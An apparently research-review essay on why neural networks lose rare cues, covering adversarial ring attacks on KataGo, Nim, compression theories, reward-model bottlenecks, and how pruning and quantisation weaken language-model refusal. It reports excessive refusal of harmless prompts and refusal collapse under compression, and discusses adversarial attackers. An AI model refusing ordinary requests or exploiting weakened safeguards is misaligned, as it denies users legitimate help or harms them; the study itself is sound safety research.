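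KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. The announcement does not mention rings, and the vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the new design to remove the weakness.

### A feature the network responds to wrongly

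"The ring" can refer to whether a group closes on itself or whether the opponent can capture that group. Recognizing the second feature would have prevented KataGo's losses. Both features can be determined from the positions of the stones. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine, which Wu added because networks sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups.

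Wang and colleagues examined the first feature with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but did not change any group's liberties or safety, or the best next move. The score changed by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

The network's output depends strongly on whether a ring is closed, which should hardly matter, and too little on the danger to the group. This differs from the pictures of birds and backgrounds, where the networks relied on a feature that predicted the label in training. Nobody has shown that closed rings predict victory in KataGo's self-play games. The strong response may be a by-product of a calculation that works on other groups.

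### Are rings too rare?

Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and self-play has no mechanism for seeking them out. Self-play may even reinforce the mistake, because if neither copy of KataGo recognises that a ring can be captured, the ring often survives and the result of the game supports the wrong evaluation. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration.

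The improvement after Wu added examples supports this explanation, but the overall rarity of rings cannot be the whole explanation. During the nine rounds of training, 18 per cent of the games were against a ring attacker, yet the final network was still vulnerable to new kinds of ring. Each particular variation remained rare. Once an attacker finds a pattern that wins, its training does little to push it toward others, so thousands of games may contain much the same ring. In the Go Magic interview, Wu lists things that can vary in any race to capture, such as the size of the eyes, the liberties both sides share, and the number of groups involved. The number of combinations grows much faster than anyone can add examples.

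According to Wu, humans can usually understand rings after a few examples, far fewer than the network needs, although rings can confuse people at first too. The rarity of rings therefore explains why the network had little chance to learn about them, but not why its learning transferred so poorly from one ring to the next.

### Does the method of judging groups fail on a ring?

Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that the network passes information around the ring and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

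A simple calculation with twelve stones in a line, each with one liberty of its own, shows how this could happen. In every round, each stone passes to each neighbour the number 1 for its own liberty plus whatever number it last received from the neighbour on the other side. After 11 rounds, each stone's own liberty plus the numbers it last received add up to 12, and further rounds change nothing. If the ends of the line are joined, the numbers keep circulating and growing, and each stone's total after t rounds is 1 + 2t. That total is 23 after 11 rounds and 81 after 40, although the group still has 12 liberties. The method is exact for every line and tree but fails on every ring, so training a network almost entirely on lines and trees would do little to replace it.

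The hypothesis explains the overconfidence and why changing one stone can transform the evaluation. It also explains why independently trained programs share the weakness, since they could all have learned the same convenient method. However, nobody has identified such a calculation inside KataGo. The network also misjudged some rings with one stone missing, where a strict count along touching stones would not loop.

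Wu describes a second rule of thumb that can fail for rings. An eye is usually false, meaning that it will not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring-shaped group appears to have two false eyes, but they work as real ones and the group lives. The rule would make this safe group look dead, which is the opposite of the mistake in the attacks. Lowering the estimated safety of every ring would therefore create new errors, so the network has to work out each ring's actual status.

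### Is the architecture to blame?

A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so it seems well suited to the kind of local counting that fails on a ring. KataGo also has components that collect information from the whole board, but all the programs that lost to ring attacks used convolutional networks, though this is only probable for two whose designs are not public.

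Convolution can't be the only cause, because the vision transformer has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained it only on games it had played against itself, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top human professionals. It still lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attacker adapted to it, and it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer.

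A network's design still makes some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* combined convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07 and the success rate of an existing attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But KataGo's seeded networks had also withstood known attacks, and this test doesn't show how the hybrid would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

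### What the activations at layer 26 show

The remaining possibility is that KataGo computes that the ring is in danger but does not use the result. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake by comparing the network's activations on positions with a closed ring and positions with a broken one. The version they attacked has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

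The activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the ring closed and compared the original network with one trained on seeded positions. They also stood out, more faintly, when the ring was safe. In a control pair where the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect.

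This is good evidence that closing the ring changes what the network computes, but it doesn't show that the network contains a ring detector. A channel that held the network's estimate of who is winning would behave the same way, because that estimate differs between closed and broken rings and between the original and the retrained network. This interpretation fits better because the differences covered the whole board instead of only the area around the ring, and the sign of the activations depended on whose turn it was.

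Wang and colleagues also caution that the channels may not be the root cause of the mistake. On one position from a real game, the seeded networks began to diverge from the older ones well before layer 26, most clearly around layers 21 and 22. The comparison of closed and broken rings covers only three pairs of positions and the control.

Both positions in a pair have the same correct evaluation, so comparing them cannot show whether the network represents the danger to the group. Testing that would require training a probe to distinguish safe closed rings from doomed ones, using many examples of both. If a simple probe succeeded, the network would contain the cue but not use it. The researchers did not train such a probe, and they did not swap activations between positions to see whether the network's moves changed.

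Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Even after the programs had trained on many examples, attackers could still find rings they misjudged, which is good evidence that they behave as if they lack the feature. But it doesn't show that the feature is missing from the networks. The networks clearly respond to closed rings, and nobody has tested whether the danger to a ring can be read from their activations.

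KataGo most likely never computed the cue reliably. Nothing suggests that it erased the stones or their liberties, and it succeeds on familiar rings but fails on new ones, as we would expect from a network that had learned several narrow rules. For individual rings, it may still have computed the cue without using it. More search improves KataGo's evaluation of these positions, so extra calculation can supply the answer, but this doesn't settle whether the network already had part of it.

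### Nim, where the deciding quantity is never rare

Rarity and difficulty are hard to separate in Go, but the game of Nim separates them. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 the calculation is:

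| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd, so the player to move can win by removing the whole heap of nine. The rule takes a few lines of code and decides every position.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program with an LSTM network to play Nim, using the same general method of self-play and tree search. Games started with five heaps of 1 to 9 counters, six heaps of 1 to 11, or seven heaps of 1 to 13. The network's accuracy in predicting the winner rose to 90 per cent with five heaps, exceeded 60 per cent with six, and stayed near 50 per cent with seven. Its choice of moves also got worse as heaps were added, from much better than random with five to almost the same as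 random with seven.

The accuracy figures for predicting the winner can be misleading because most positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses, so a network that always answered "win" would also score 90 per cent if every position counted equally. With seven heaps, it would score about 94 per cent. The accuracy of the moves is better evidence because Zhou and Riis compared it with a random player's.

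Nim is hard for a network to learn because the winner depends on the parity of every binary column of the heap sizes. If one heap is hidden, the others may not show who is winning. In Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is likely to win, so a network can begin with a rough estimate and improve it. Self-play makes Nim harder still because it labels every position by who won the game, and an untrained program often loses from winning positions. The network therefore learns from many wrong labels, and its poor evaluations then misdirect the search that produces the next labels.

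Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it handles well. KataGo is close to a champion against ordinary opponents, but the ring attacker wins by steering the game away from those positions. The seven-heap Nim program became neither a champion nor an expert, because playing well from any position requires the calculation it had not learned.

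The problem is milder in chess. In a position built to imitate Nim, Leela Chess Zero's network gave a losing move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning move 21 per cent. Search corrected the choice after examining only a few positions. Such positions are uncommon in chess, and the network can evaluate most of the positions that follow from them, which gives search the reliable evaluations it lacks in large games of Nim.

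### Which account would have predicted these failures?

The compression accounts, together with the ranking of features by frequency and size, make different predictions for the two games:

| Account | Danger to a ring in Go | Column rule in Nim |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | retained | retained |
| Description length of the rule as written | learned with enough examples | learned early |
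| Description length measured from learning speed | learned late, if costly to learn | learned late |
| Ranking by frequency and size | low priority | highest priority |
| Observed | new kinds of ring still misjudged | not learned with seven heaps |

The information bottleneck fails most clearly on Nim. Its ideal representation would be a single bit indicating whether the player to move can win, and no useful representation could be more compressed. The objective doesn't explain why that bit would be hard to compute. The theory also doesn't predict trouble with rings, except that a network close to the optimum could neglect almost any rare cue.

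Description length explains the Go result better. When KataGo puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent and then loses, its prediction loss on that position is about 6.6 bits. If a correct rule for rings took 10,000 bits to learn and saved 6.6 bits each time, it would save as many bits as it took to learn after about 1,500 occurrences. That would take 1.5 billion positions if such rings appeared in one position per million, but only about 1.9 million if they appeared in one per 1,250. These figures are invented, but they show why adding a few examples could help so much. The continued success of new attackers suggests that the network did not learn one rule for all rings. If it learned a separate rule for each kind, each rule would have to save at least as many bits as it took to learn.

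For Nim, the answer depends entirely on how we measure description length. The written rule is very short, so a code based on short programs would predict that networks learn it early. A code based on how quickly a network learns would give parity a long description and correctly predict the failure, but only after someone had trained networks on parity and seen that they learn it slowly. Zhou and Riis expected their program to struggle because of this earlier evidence about parity, and they did not need a theory of compression to apply it.

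Someone could in principle have made the same measurement for Go, but only if they already suspected that rings were worth testing. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until their attacker found it.

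## Are safety-relevant cues lost more often than other cues?

Besides rings, KataGo may neglect many shapes that never make it lose a game, and training an attacker only to win would not reward finding them. Famous failures therefore can't show whether networks lose dangerous cues more often than harmless ones, so we need studies that examine both.

### Two meanings of "systematically lost"

The claim that networks systematically lose safety-relevant cues can mean two things, and evidence for one may not support the other. The *matched claim* is that networks are more likely to lose a safety-relevant cue than another cue of the same frequency, difficulty and weight in the training loss. If so, a road classifier would be less likely to learn the sign for a closed bridge than an equally small and rare sign that affected the label just as much but had no bearing on safety. The *overall claim*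 is that networks lose a larger share of safety-relevant cues than of other cues, for whatever reason. This could be true just because safety-relevant cues tend to be rare, hard to recognise or lightly weighted.

Suppose networks lose 40 per cent of rare cues and 5 per cent of common ones, whatever the cues mean, and that most safety-relevant cues are rare while most others are common:

| | Rare cues lost | Common cues lost | Total lost |
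|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safety-relevant cues | 32 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 33 |
| 100 other cues | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 12 |

Here the overall claim is true but the matched claim is false. If safety training made 60 of the rare safety-relevant cues common, each group would lose 12 cues, so the overall claim would be false too.

The compression accounts give no reason to expect the matched claim to be true, because the loss has no term for danger unless engineers add one. A toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that weighting alone can determine which features a network keeps. A small network had to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. All the features were equally common and equally hard, but each counted only 90 per cent as much in the loss as the one before it. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 with the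 lowest weights, as the utility ranking would lead us to expect. Each of those 10 counted less than a tenth as much as the first feature.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make a related argument about whole solutions instead of single features. They compare a simple solution that is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what its designers intended, with a complex one that does. Given n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers whichever solution has the smaller value of

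n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the aligned solution lowers the loss by 0.001 per example and its λ is larger by 10. The learner then prefers the misaligned solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples. If the situations that separate the two solutions were ten times rarer, the saving would be 0.0001 and the switch would come at about 1.4 million.

Applying this to ordinary training also requires assuming that training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. Even then, the argument supports only the overall claim, and only where good behaviour is complicated and the data seldom test it. The same formula would favour a simple aligned solution over a complex misaligned one.

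### Reward models with an information bottleneck

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and usually learns to do so from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, so a reward model that responds to irrelevant features can badly distort the language model's behaviour. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, proposed an information bottleneck to filter out such features. Other remedies compare or combine several reward models, but *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) points out that these methods treat each model as a black box and reveal little about how it represents rare inputs.

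In *Compression at a Cost*, a 2026 conference paper, Liu and Shukla ran the most direct test of what a bottleneck removes. They used safety-oriented preference data to train reward models with a bottleneck, and varied the penalty β. Here a larger β means more compression, the reverse of its role in Tishby's formula. To see which features survived, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one on the representation just before the bottleneck and one on the representation just after it.

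All the features classed as spurious disappeared, while the safety-relevant ones weakened but remained. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ordinary models had a higher average score than the best bottleneck model.

The safety-relevant features did better than the spurious ones, so this result is weaker evidence that compression endangers safety cues than it first appears. A test of the matched claim would compare safety-relevant features with features that are just as useful and frequent but unrelated to safety, such as whether an answer is in the right language. The lower RewardBench average suggests that features of that kind may have suffered more. Liu and Shukla describe the compressed models as highly specialised safety auditors that had become worse at judging answers in general. One simple explanation is that the training data contain safety-oriented preference pairs,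 which make safety cues common and often decisive. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict inside a reward model, so gains on one may come at the expense of the other. *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) examines this conflict.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers assign the labels "spurious" and "safety-relevant". To find safety-relevant features, for example, *SAFER* (2025) selects those whose activation differs strongly between preferred and rejected answers in a safety data set, then uses GPT-4o to rate their relevance to safety and keeps those with the top rating. Such a label describes what a feature appears to respond to, which may not be what it actually tracks.

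In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) describe an autoencoder whose features cleanly separated good from bad reasoning. Most of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. About 99 per cent of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the bad ones, and a classifier that only counted words also told the two groups apart fairly well.

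A spurious feature can still predict the label, and an information bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the label. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives the example of length. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer, so length predicts the preference labels and the bottleneck should keep it. The paper's method avoids this by penalising only information about biases named in advance. If every spurious feature in Liu and Shukla's models really vanished, those features probably predicted the labels poorly, and the bottleneck removed what it was supposed to remove. The biases that cause trouble in practice are harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models still favour overconfident answers, the style of particular models, and answers in certain positions.

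A feature that has "disappeared" is not necessarily erased, because an autoencoder trained after the bottleneck may split the same information among different features. A probe trained to read that feature would be a better test. A "weakened" feature does not necessarily have less influence, because halving every activation and doubling the weights that read them leaves the scores unchanged.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on several data sets, including harmless examples about medical politeness. In one model, every data set shrank the spread of the scores to between a third and a sixth of its original size, yet overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than 5.5 percentage points. The study also had something close to a matched control. On safety questions, the harmful data sets shrank the scores 1.36 and 1.51 times as much as the politeness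 data did, compared with 0.97 to 1.23 times on other questions. But harmful training data caused that extra loss, so it is weak evidence of how compression affects safety cues in general.

### What pruning removes from image classifiers

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by a different amount from the overall average:

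| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so the 68 classes in the second row are weak evidence of an effect. Chance can't explain the 637 in the last row. The classes that did worse than average lost more than the others gained. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, had a milder effect. Rounding the weights to 8 bits affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method.

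On about 10 per cent of the test images, networks pruned by 90 per cent usually gave a different answer from unpruned ones. These images were already difficult for an unpruned network, which classified 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all images. People who inspected a sample found a wrong or inadequate label on 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. They judged that 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. So pruning mostly changed answers that were already doubtful, and some of the changes did no harm because the recorded label was wrong. Hooker and colleagues examined every class, so their results don't depend on which failures people happened to notice, but ImageNet has few classes in which a mistake would be dangerous.

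Medical images provide more direct evidence. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions by four methods, removing up to 95 per cent of the weights. In the X-ray data, 44,625 training images had the label "no finding" and only 88 showed the rarest condition. With all four methods, accuracy generally fell sooner and further for rarer conditions. Two of the methods removed weights from a trained network without retraining it, while the other two removed them before training. The trend appeared with both kinds of method, so it isn't merely damage that further training would have repaired. The results for individual rare conditions are noisy, though, since one of them had only 55 test images.

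The rarest class in the skin data, with 203 training images, is dermatofibroma, a benign growth. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, has more than 1,000. If frequency decides what pruning removes, the network should lose the harmless growth before the cancer. Khalid and colleagues grouped the classes by frequency, not danger, so their results favour the overall claim only for diseases that are both rare and dangerous. Testing the matched claim would require comparing malignant and benign lesions that are about equally common and equally hard to recognise.

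Khalid and colleagues examined one layer of an X-ray classifier after the smallest 95 per cent of its weights had been removed. Only 3 per cent of the layer's activations were close to zero, but the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the layer's activations was practically zero throughout, so small changes to them had almost no effect on the score. The pruned network may therefore have kept information about a disease but stopped using it. But active units can also carry nothing useful, and the study did not train probes to find out what these units carried.

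### Refusal in smaller language models

For a language model, the safety-relevant cue is often the harmfulness of a request, and refusal is the usual evidence that the model responds to it. Shrinking a model can weaken refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports the effect of removing whole layers from small models of several families. The models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51 per cent afterwards.

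But a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the cue. The unpruned Qwen model in the same study refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones, a difference of 46 percentage points. After pruning and retraining on data without safety examples, it refused 50 and 6 per cent, a difference of 44. The model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt nearly as well but refused both much less often. When the retraining data included safety examples, the refusals of unsafe prompts returned, and so did the excessive refusals of harmless ones. This supports the view that how a cue fares depends on its share of the training data.

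Quantised models matter more in practice, because people who run a chatbot on a laptop or phone often use a copy with 4-bit weights. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantised versions of six models. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. The largest fall was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

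These figures show that a developer can't infer safety from general quality, but not that quantisation damages safety cues more than comparable cues. The quality scores average over whole answers, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few words. A fairer comparison would use other choices made at the start of an answer, such as which language to answer in.

A further result looks more like support for the matched claim, but differences in weight size may explain it. Kadadekar identified "safety-associated" neurons, the 5 per cent in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and found that quantisation changed them 1.39 times as much as the other neurons. The extra error did not predict which versions had stopped refusing. Neurons with strongly varying activations may have larger weights, which lead to larger rounding errors whatever the neurons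 respond to. We could check this by selecting neurons in the same way for a harmless contrast, such as cookery and law, and comparing their errors.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components as critical for refusal and found that removing them had almost the same effect as removing randomly chosen components. In a model that had already lost half of its weights, the rate of genuine refusals was 32.5 per cent after the critical components were removed and 32.6 per cent after the random ones were.

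### A matched test of rounding errors

A 4-bit model differs from the original by one particular set of rounding errors. If refusal were unusually fragile, almost any disturbance of the same size should weaken it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on two small chat models whose refusals had changed after quantisation. Write W for the original weights and E for the rounding errors, so that the 4-bit model has weights W + E. Kaya built a mirror version, W − E, and six random versions that either shuffled the errors or replaced them with noise of the same size:

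| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful output | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit model | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror version | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Quantisation made one model less safe and the other more likely to refuse. The random versions moved refusal by several points in both directions but averaged close to zero, and reversing the errors reversed the estimated effect. The change in refusal in these models therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, not on a general tendency for refusal to break down under small disturbances. A third model showed no significant change in either setting Kaya tested.

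The results behind the average vary somewhat. For Llama, the three shuffled versions alone averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real effect. Kaya also supplied a compliant opening for Qwen's reply but let Llama begin its own. For Qwen's main result, Kaya's own labels of the answers gave an increase of 19.4 points, while the automatic judge gave 6.2, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The experiment matched the disturbances by size but didn't compare refusal with any other behaviour, so it can't rule out the matched claim.

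Earlier studies disagree about how quantisation affects refusal. Kadadekar reported that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal of direct requests by 23 points, while Kaya found that AWQ made practically no difference to the same model's compliance with more elaborate prompts. Differences in prompts and software help to explain the disagreement, as do the errors particular to each quantised copy. Individual answers are even less reliable as evidence, because an 8-bit copy changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

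Llama's 4-bit copy was also no better at recognising harm. It refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Its tendency to refuse had increased, whereas the pruned Qwen model's had decreased.

### Narrow margins and safety training

If danger doesn't determine which decisions change, the margin by which a model makes them might. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied quantised reward models, which decide between two answers by comparing their scores. Let m be the difference between the scores at full precision and σ the typical size of the noise that quantisation adds to it. If the noise is normally distributed, the decision reverses with probability

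Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of half of σ, the probability is 31 per cent. At twice σ it is 2.3 per cent, and at three times σ about 0.1 per cent. The measured rates were mostly somewhat lower than this. Across 30 combinations of model and method, 89 to 100 per cent of all reversals had a margin below twice σ.

The average score can hide these reversals. After quantisation, one language model used as a judge changed 6.4 per cent of its decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points because 94 changes went in one direction and 96 in the other. The affected images in Hooker and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since the full networks often misclassified them too.

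On this account, a safety-relevant cue is at risk of being lost when it decides the answer by only a small margin. Safety training may widen that margin, which would be a strong objection to the overall claim. Developers show models many harmful requests and reward refusal, which makes some rare cues frequent and heavily weighted. Conklin and colleagues found that post-training raises preference information, which is consistent with this.

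*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that quantised versions of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model refused about 98 per cent of openly harmful requests, even at about one bit per weight, but produced unprompted stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions. Ferrara suggests that training rewards refusal directly and gives it a wide margin, but seldom rewards avoiding stereotypes in free text.

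This explanation is plausible, but the data only partly support it. Compression hardly changed the rate of stereotypes on one set of questions, which an independent judge put at 24 per cent in the 4-bit version and 27 per cent in both smaller ones. On another set, the rate rose from 13.5 per cent in the 4-bit version to 23.0 per cent in the 2-bit version, which is better evidence of a narrow margin. Safety training also does not always protect refusal, as the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B shows. Kadadekar's models had at most about 7 billion weights, and size may account for part of the difference.

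Training also seems to change how a model organises harmful behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that different kinds of harmful output depend on a shared set of weights, and that alignment training concentrates the behaviour in fewer weights. Removing those weights increased refusal in models with alignment training and decreased it in models without.

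Pruning can weaken or strengthen a safety behaviour, depending on the rule for choosing which weights to remove. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing 3 per cent of the weights in a single uniform pass cut a model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. Repeatedly removing selected weights that contributed to unsafe answers gave a better balance of safety and usefulness.

### Recognising harm without refusing

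Several results suggest that a model can represent the harmfulness of a request and still fail to act on it. In Kadadekar's study, quantisation barely changed the refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states that influences whether a model refuses. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every quantised version tested, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

This is consistent with an unused feature but doesn't prove there is one, because the direction can survive even if particular requests no longer produce the right value along it. Kaya therefore measured those values. In the 4-bit Qwen model, quantisation shifted them away from refusal by 0.80 in the setting where harmful output increased, and by 1.42 in the setting where it didn't. In several other versions, including one with random noise and one in a different 4-bit format, the values shifted by nearly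 0.80 without the model becoming less safe. The value along this direction is evidently a poor guide to what the model will do. It also measures the tendency to refuse, and a model might recognise harm in some other way.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* tracked the estimated probability of a word that begins a refusal across the model's layers. For harmful inputs, it rose from 0.05 per cent at layer 12 to 1.4 per cent at layer 16 and 19.6 per cent at layer 37. For harmless inputs, it stayed below 2.5 per cent. The two groups clearly differed in the later layers, although most of the probability still went to words that don't begin a refusal.

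Compressing a prompt may also stop a model from refusing requests it still recognizes as harmful. Some systems condense a long text into a compact internal representation before the model reads it. Developers train these systems to preserve enough information to reconstruct the text, but don't include safety examples in the training. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) argues that the condensed version can keep the meaning of a harmful request but change the pattern of numbers that normally triggers a refusal. This could happen without any loss of information, as measured by mutual information. It would explain weaker refusals after compression, but other explanations are possible. A test would have to show that the model still identifies the request as harmful.

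*Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a way to measure danger recognition inside models at different levels of quantisation. It notes that quantisation sometimes strengthens refusal, which agrees with Kaya's results for Llama. Most of these studies can't distinguish a lost cue from a change in the model's tendency to refuse. Measuring recognition and refusal on the same prompts would help to separate the two.

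### Losses that nobody records

Ordinary testing of medical imaging models has missed some failures because the data lacked the right labels. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, points out that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, including solid and partly solid ones. Performance differed by up to 20 per cent on clinically important subgroups of this kind. An average can easily hide such differences. If a program detects 70 per cent of a cancer type that makes up one case in twenty, and 90 per cent of other cancers, its overall detection rate is still 89 per cent.

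However, 20 per cent is the largest difference, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were looking for subgroups that matter to patients. Networks may do just as badly on subgroups with no medical significance. Field evidence usually has this problem, because people are more likely to investigate a missed tumour, which can harm a patient, than a classifier's failure to tell two harmless scars apart. A collection of investigated cases would therefore make it look as if networks lost safety-relevant cues more often, even if they lost every kind of cue equally often.

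The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because people only notice failures they can detect. Hospitals usually check performance by recorded categories such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that these checks miss failures caused by image properties that clinical records don't mention, such as subtle differences in how a machine produced the image. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), hidden failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, and the causes include shortcuts such as hospital-specific marks. These causes make a cue vulnerable whether or not it is relevant to safety, which again fits the overall claim better than the matched one.

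A fair test would count all failures equally, however harmful, and compare dangerous cues with harmless ones of equal frequency, difficulty and weight in the loss. In a network trained from scratch, the test would almost certainly find no difference, because the loss doesn't depend on what a cue means to people. A pretrained language model may be different, because it has already been trained on a lot of text about danger, and safety training has taught it to respond to harmful requests differently from other requests. Its responses to a harmful request and an equally rare harmless one may differ in margin or in how many weights they depend on, so quantising or pruning could affect them differently.

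## How can a missing cue be found and restored?

Whether or not danger makes a cue more likely to go missing, an engineer first has to notice that it is missing, and average test scores are a poor guide. Suppose the sign for a closed bridge appears in one road picture in 100,000. The probability that a random test set of 100,000 pictures contains no sign at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

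Even a classifier that misses every sign loses at most 0.001 percentage points of accuracy in the long run, which nobody would notice.

A few successes are not enough to show that a network handles the sign. If the classifier failed on 1 per cent of signs, it would get n of them right in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. An engineer therefore needs about 300 pictures of the sign, all classified correctly, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Collecting that many by random sampling would take about 30 million pictures. The engineer could instead construct 300, but the result would hold only for signs like those in the constructed pictures.

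A small random sample can reveal more when failure is a matter of degree. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a language model was to give a harmful answer to each test prompt, even if it usually refused. They found that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. If one prompt in n has a probability of at least p, then −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to about 1.78, so one prompt in 100,000 should reach a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

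Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of the forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some missed badly. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones and that the most dangerous test prompts already show the start of the trend. If a cue changes the model's behaviour only when it is present, test prompts without it may not show that trend.

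### What each test can prove

An engineer who suspects that a network misses a particular cue can begin with matched pairs, inputs that differ only in that cue. The ordinary and three-legged ostriches were one such pair, and the Go positions with closed and broken rings were another. If the cue is a sign, and adding it to a picture changes the output from "proceed" to "stop", the network uses the sign, at least in pictures of that kind. If the output stays the same, the network may have erased the sign, left it unused or never computed its meaning. Editing can also leave traces, such as a blurred edge, that could change the output, so the engineer needs control pairs with an equally large edit that doesn't involve the cue.

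Shuffling a feature across the test pictures measures how much the network relies on it on average. If a cue appears in a fraction q of the pictures, shuffling changes it in a fraction 2q(1 − q). For the bridge sign, this is one picture in 50,000, so the test would show almost no reliance on it. In a constructed set where half of the pictures contain the sign, shuffling changes half of them.

Probes can help explain why an output doesn't respond to a cue. They need a balanced set of pictures, because a probe that always outputs "no sign" is right 99.999 per cent of the time on ordinary ones. Comparing a simple probe with a powerful one then helps to distinguish cues the network never computed, cues it erased and cues it kept but doesn't use.

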